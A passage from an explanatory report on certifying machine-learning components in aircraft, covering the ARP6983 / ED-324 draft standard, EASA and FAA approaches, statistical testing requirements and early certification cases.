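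This design stores the weights in a separate data file, so the team can retrain the model without changing the program. Dmitriev and colleagues had judged the effects of such a file impossible to verify for a large network, but Valot and colleagues verify them statistically. The average error must be below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, which is 300 kg for a ten-tonne aircraft. The test set must also be large enough to give 99% confidence that the average error over all inputs in the domain is within 5% of the average measured on the test set.

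The system includes a second model that detects inputs unlike the training data. The developers train this safeguard without labelled examples, so it falls outside the draft's scope.

### From a safety target to an error rate

Requirements such as "3%" or "90%" need a basis. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) expects that ML constituents, unlike conventional software, will need a numerical safety target as well as an assurance level, and works through an example to connect the two. The committee drew on parts of this work in its own.

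The example is a system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about "No Entry" signs. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses the sign in each image independently with probability *p*, the probability of failure is

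P = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

A *p* of 0.124 just meets the target. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a P of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. So a network that misses one image in ten is good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000, provided its errors are independent.

The network's errors on consecutive video images are correlated because the images are nearly identical. In the extreme case where the network always succeeds or fails on all 12 together, the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges the dependence and uses the formula only to set requirements. Developers would have to verify the result on realistic sequences.

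Pai also estimates that the developers need 26,393 independent test images. With that many, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the measured miss rate is off by more than 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. The formula works for any distribution of inputs, so it may overstate how many they need. But images from the same approach to the same sign do not count as independent.

### How many failure-free tests would be enough

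A simple calculation, which comes from neither the draft nor Pai, illustrates the limit of testing. If a system's true probability of failure per trial is *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent and representative trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* ≈ 3/*p*, so about 3/*p* trials without a failure are needed for 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below *p*.

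| Probability of failure per trial | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ (Pai's target) | 15,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

A trial is one occasion on which the function has to work, such as one taxi operation past a sign. The limits for hazards are per flight hour, so to compare a failure rate per trial with them, an engineer must know how often the occasion arises and how often a failure would lead to the hazard. An assurance level is also not a probability, so passing the 300,000 trials for 10⁻⁵, the figure paired with level C, would not qualify a system for level C. Completing the work for that level would not demonstrate any particular failure rate either.

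Real projects would often need more trials than the table suggests. A single failure raises the number required from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, and a retrained model is a new function, so the count starts again. The trials must also be representative, which is harder to achieve, and running more of them does not ensure it.

### Objectives that may be impossible to verify

Some critics doubt that developers can achieve learning assurance as EASA describes it. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) reports the criticism that some of EASA's objectives can be verified only by experiment and others not at all, but it still builds on EASA's process.

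In *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components*, de Grancey, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2024) tested the objectives on a network that imitates a standard model of the Earth's magnetic field. This should be an easy case, because the existing model supplies the correct answer for any input. They still found ambiguous definitions, prohibitive computing requirements and very limited theoretical guarantees.

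Generalisation is the clearest example. EASA asks developers for a numerical bound on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. But *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that EASA concedes in its own guidance that the theoretical bounds are typically too loose for large networks. The paper offers an alternative for networks that can be compared with a lookup table, in which the developer checks the network against every entry and stores each deviation. This gives certainty about the entries but not about values between them, and it doesn't work for camera images because there are far too many possible inputs to check.

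Showing that a dataset is complete and representative is similarly difficult, because developers need to know how conditions vary in the real world. Christensen and colleagues cite an EASA-sponsored project that found this hard to establish.

These criticisms concern EASA's objectives rather than the committee's draft, but both use the W-shaped process and the concept of learning assurance. Valot and colleagues write that the draft also requires a constituent to meet its performance requirements on data outside the training and test sets. For a camera system, developers can support a claim to have met this requirement only with samples and argument.

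SAE International and EUROCAE argue that the draft limits the damage if that support proves weak. The level C ceiling keeps ML constituents out of functions where a failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, and the ban on learning in service keeps the model fixed. The usual hazard assessment still applies, and the constituent has a defined boundary within the wider system. The committee describes the approach as incremental and cautious.

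This is a reasonable answer to the risk, but an objective that could not be verified still cannot be, and a major failure can still injure people. The same presentation describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, yet it also treats safety as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. A network that misses one image in ten can be "correct" only by meeting a statistical requirement, so the safety case depends on how well the tests represent real use and how the rest of the system handles the misses. Belcaid and colleagues hoped to add an independent monitor that used no machine learning, but they expected that one would be hard to find for a function that consists almost entirely of interpreting images.

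## Ballots, regulators and first approvals, 2022 to 2026

In 2021 the committee expected to publish its first standard in 2022. In December 2023 it was still reviewing Draft 5B, with about 40 members meeting in São José dos Campos, Brazil, and more than 100 joining online. SAE Update (2024) reported strong backing from EASA, the FAA and Brazil's ANAC, and called the planned first issue a "minimum viable product", a software term for a version with just enough in it to be useful. By 2025, however, EASA had set conditions for recognising the standard, and the FAA had objected to its emphasis.

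### Ballots and missed dates

SAE committee members approve a document by ballot, voting on the draft and sending comments. The first ballot on ARP6983 closed on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE. The committee then finished Draft 7 at a meeting in Brussels, as reported in Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification*. On 1 August, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited anyone who registered to comment on that draft until mid-September. The committee was still dealing with the ballot comments during the consultation, so the text was due to change.

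The consultation brought extensive comments too, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which also reports strong agreement on the technical content since then. SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. Neither organisation seems to have announced the result, and the publication date kept moving:

| When the committee or EUROCAE gave the date | Planned publication |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2022 |
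| Mid-2025 | End of 2025 |
| August 2025 | June 2026 |
| Annual report for 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| October 2026 | End of 2026 |

The last date comes from EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page, which still listed ED-324 as a draft on 27 October 2026. An earlier version of the page gave the end of 2025 as the due date, so the date slipped by a year in little more than a year.

### A recommended practice, and only for machine learning

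The document's title also changed, as did its designation, from AS6983 to ARP6983 by the end of 2023. An AS, or Aerospace Standard, contains specific requirements. An ARP, or Aerospace Recommended Practice, is a guide to engineering practice and may include material that engineers have not yet widely accepted, such as learning assurance. The change need not weaken the document, since the FAA recognised ARP4754A, which was also a recommended practice.

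EUROCAE consulted on the draft under the title *Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI* and now lists it as *Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning*. "Machine Learning" is more accurate than "AI", since the first issue covers only one kind of machine learning. The new title also drops "certification approval", which only regulators can give, and adds "considerations", a word also used in the full title of DO-178C. Engineers have started using the unfinished text. In August 2026, Valot and colleagues were still citing the 2025 consultation draft, under a version of its old title.

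The committee finished one document in this period, a 25-page taxonomy of AI techniques that SAE International issued on 12 December 2024 as Aerospace Information Report AIR6987 and EUROCAE issued as ER-027. The taxonomy focuses mostly on supervised learning and contains no objectives or safety guidance. It gives developers and regulators common names for techniques, which they need because the draft standard defines its scope by technique.

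EUROCAE plans companion reports on human factors and information security for the end of 2026. Others, covering supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, are due by the end of June 2027. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish the use cases in the second quarter of 2026, the same quarter as the standard. On the current schedule, the first companies to apply the standard will have to do so without the use cases.

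The reinforcement learning report is a gap analysis, like the statement of concerns the committee began with. More than five years after that statement, the committee had not published the standard meant to close those gaps. A second issue of the standard, covering reinforcement learning, is therefore unlikely to follow soon after the first.

### EASA writes the guidance first

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as "top-down, standards-first". The agency first sets out what it expects of machine learning in general, then applies these expectations to products. It has set them out mainly in concept papers, which guide applicants but have no legal force.

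The papers classify AI systems by how they share work with people. In EASA (2026), Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention at the time. These levels are separate from design assurance levels. A tool that suggests a cruising altitude and one that warns of a collision could both be Level 1, although a failure of the collision warning would be far more serious.

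The first issue of EASA's guidance, in 2021, covered Level 1, and the second, in March 2024, added Level 2. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. EASA's guidance on reinforcement learning is about a year ahead of even the committee's gap analysis.

EASA also takes applications before its rules are ready. It imposes objectives from the concept papers on individual projects, through special conditions and documents called certification review items. Its limits are close to those in the committee's draft. It accepts only offline supervised learning and allows no machine learning in items at level A or B. EASA refuses to lower the rigour required of a network because it is one part of a larger system. On a strict reading, this could rule out the runway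 sign classifier's design, which used two level D networks to build a level C system.

Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that EASA expected to grant the first formal approvals by the end of that year. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA listed its guidance, research and rulemaking but no approved product, and described assistance to aircrew as something industry was exploring. EASA may have approved a product by then, but it would probably have mentioned the approval in the paper.

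### The first European rules

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is leading to binding rules for AI in aviation. The act sets requirements for high-risk AI, and its Article 108 carries them into aviation law. EASA responded on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal is to apply this general framework to particular fields, such as aircraft certification and air traffic management. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave its date as 2026. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet answered them or published the second proposal.

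EUROCAE reports that the first proposal refers to the draft ED-324. This is a good sign for the committee, but the reference does not make the draft an accepted means of compliance. The standard could meet only part of the proposed requirements, since its first issue does not cover human factors or ethics.

EASA has told the committee what it needs before it can recognise the standard, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues:

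- The standard must continue to serve both aircraft certification and air traffic systems.
- It must cover ML constituents and models from end to end.
- It must reflect a wide range of industry practice, drawn from several use cases and from research and certification projects.

Draft 7 appears to meet the first two conditions, since it applies in the air and on the ground and covers development from requirements to the implemented model. The third is harder to judge while the use cases are unpublished and few certification projects have reported results. EASA also worried that the standard would come too late for its rulemaking. The standard was not ready for the first proposal, but EASA's own work has moved slowly enough that a text published around the end of 2026 could still be in time for the final rules.

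EASA also has critics who think it is moving too fast. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that people must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can follow how they reach a result. Taken literally, this would exclude most networks that interpret images. EASA is less strict in its concept papers, where it expects developers who cannot fully explain a model's internal logic to address the remaining risk with other safety measures.

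### The FAA starts with applications

The FAA began looking at machine learning around 2021 or 2022, somewhat later than EASA. It held technical meetings with industry and used the results in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Under this plan, applicants use existing rules and methods except where these are clearly inadequate. The first projects should be of low criticality. The FAA will start with "learned" models, which are frozen before use, rather than "learning" models, which continue to adapt.

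Where existing methods fall short, the FAA and the applicant agree on a solution for that particular project and record the certification problem and how the applicant will resolve it in an issue paper. The FAA expects to write general guidance once it has learned from enough of these cases. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes guidance from both agencies as still in development.

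The roadmap favours industry standards, so the FAA objects to ARP6983's emphasis on process, not to having a standard. The agency wants evidence about the finished model under six characteristics, and applicants should write requirements for each. The helicopter weight estimator built by Valot and colleagues illustrates them below. The percentages are requirements from that project, and the other examples are hypothetical.

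| Characteristic | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected answers in the data | Estimated weights compared with recorded weights |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain, and outside it | The estimate it gives during a manoeuvre that the domain excludes |
| Expected error | The error to expect when the model makes predictions in use | An average error below 3% of maximum take-off weight |
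| Level of confidence | How well the statistics support the result | 99% confidence that the measured average error is close to the true one |
| Sensitivity | How far the output moves when an input changes | The shift in the estimate after a small sensor error |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Flights at every permitted combination of speed, altitude and load |

Valot and colleagues had the committee's draft and still wrote numerical requirements for error and confidence. A developer can therefore follow the draft and produce much of what the FAA wants. The dispute is about whether the standard should require that material, and in what detail.

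The FAA also defines "unintended" behaviour narrowly, as a model's behaviour on inputs outside the operational design domain. A network that misreads a sign in ordinary daylight would therefore be making an error, but its behaviour would not count as unintended. In 2021 the committee was also concerned about unexpected behaviour within the domain, the kind that structural coverage used to help find.

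The FAA sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as good places to gain experience. The draft could allow machine learning in a light aircraft for a function whose failure would be fatal, although the same function would be far outside its limits on an airliner. This is because the draft sets a maximum design assurance level, and the level that a given failure requires depends on the aircraft. A catastrophic failure requires level A on an airliner, but EUROCAE notes that it may require only level C on many light aircraft.

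Light aircraft may also get their own standard. EUROCAE's WG-127 is writing one for software in lower-risk applications and intends to include how developers can use AI in them. The group planned to have a draft ready for consultation in 2026.

### The cruise-level case

The best-documented American case is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company replaced a conventional algorithm with a compact neural network because the algorithm needed a lot of computing. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because little was at stake.

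Collins began with a white paper for the FAA, which contained:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the training procedure, with its tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with the regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of aircraft equipment. Although the network was only one component of the software, the FAA did not relax its demands.

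The case shows that a company can reach agreement with the FAA on a neural network without a new standard, which supports those who argued for tailoring the existing ones. However, it is weak evidence for levels more critical than D, because Collins did not have to solve the problems of traceability and structural coverage that arise there. The function was also unusually easy to check, because the conventional algorithm could supply a reference answer for as many test cases as Collins wanted, and nobody has such an algorithm for recognising a drone or a runway sign.

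Unlike a certificate, an issue paper only records an acceptable method for one company's project, and the company still has to apply that method successfully. The next applicant can learn from the precedent but has to negotiate its own agreement, a step that a recognised standard is supposed to remove. Collins's white paper described how the company had gathered the data and trained the network, as well as the test results that the FAA emphasises.

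### Judging the process or the result

SAE International and EUROCAE defended the draft at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025. They argued that a process built on objectives systematically limits development errors and unintended behaviour, and that the draft adds rules only where machine learning is new. They rejected the idea that the draft neglects results, saying that it requires developers to set and meet system-level requirements for performance and data quality.

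Their case is strongest when test results can't show how well a network will handle new data. Two networks could score equally well on the same 10,000 images, even though one team had kept those images out of its training data and the other had let copies leak in. Only the first team's score would be good evidence of performance on new images, and an assessor would need records of the development process to tell the two apart.

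The alternative is to ask directly whether the product has the properties that matter. The best-developed version of this in aviation is the Overarching Properties, which specialists from the FAA, NASA and industry worked out in the 2010s as a possible alternative to detailed process objectives. There are three:

- **Intent.** The defined behaviour is what people actually want from the system.
- **Correctness.** The implementation does what the definition says, under foreseeable conditions.
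- **Innocuity.** Any part of the implementation that the definition does not call for does no unacceptable harm.

At the University of Stuttgart, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, applied both EASA's objectives and the Overarching Properties to one system. Their work shows that the property-based route is a real option for machine learning and that a developer could attempt both, though one university exercise on a single system is not enough to establish which method regulators should prefer.

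The small distance network with the wrong weight fails on correctness however carefully it was trained, and an assessor who looked only at the training records could miss this. Innocuity is much harder to apply. In handwritten software, an engineer can point to code that no requirement calls for and ask what harm it could do, but a network produces wanted and unwanted behaviour from the same weights, so there is usually no separate part to examine.

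The FAA's list also depends partly on process, since nobody can tell from the finished model alone whether the data was complete. Adding the six characteristics to the standard as required results looks easier than assessing a model with no rules for its data.

### What disagreement would cost

A manufacturer that sells an aircraft in the United States and Europe needs both regulators to accept it. This is fairly simple for ordinary software because both recognise DO-178C. If the regulators adopt different methods for machine learning, the manufacturer will have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the extra cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They give no figures, and as engineers at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins they have an interest in a common standard. But the risk is plausible for modest functions. For example,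 a network that saves some computing power when it suggests a cruising altitude may not be worth two certification campaigns.

They want both agencies to recognise ARP6983 / ED-324 once it is published. Until then, they suggest that the FAA and EASA run joint pilot projects, publish more of what they expect in common cases, and use the existing US–EU safety agreement to accept each other's findings. They advise companies to build modular ML components that can satisfy the stricter regulator on each point.

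A company can usually measure a finished model's sensitivity or expected error if a regulator asks, but it cannot easily document afterwards how it chose and labelled its training data, or prove that nobody looked at the test set. A developer who does not know which approach will prevail therefore has good reason to keep records for EASA and the committee from the first day, and to add the FAA's measurements at the end.
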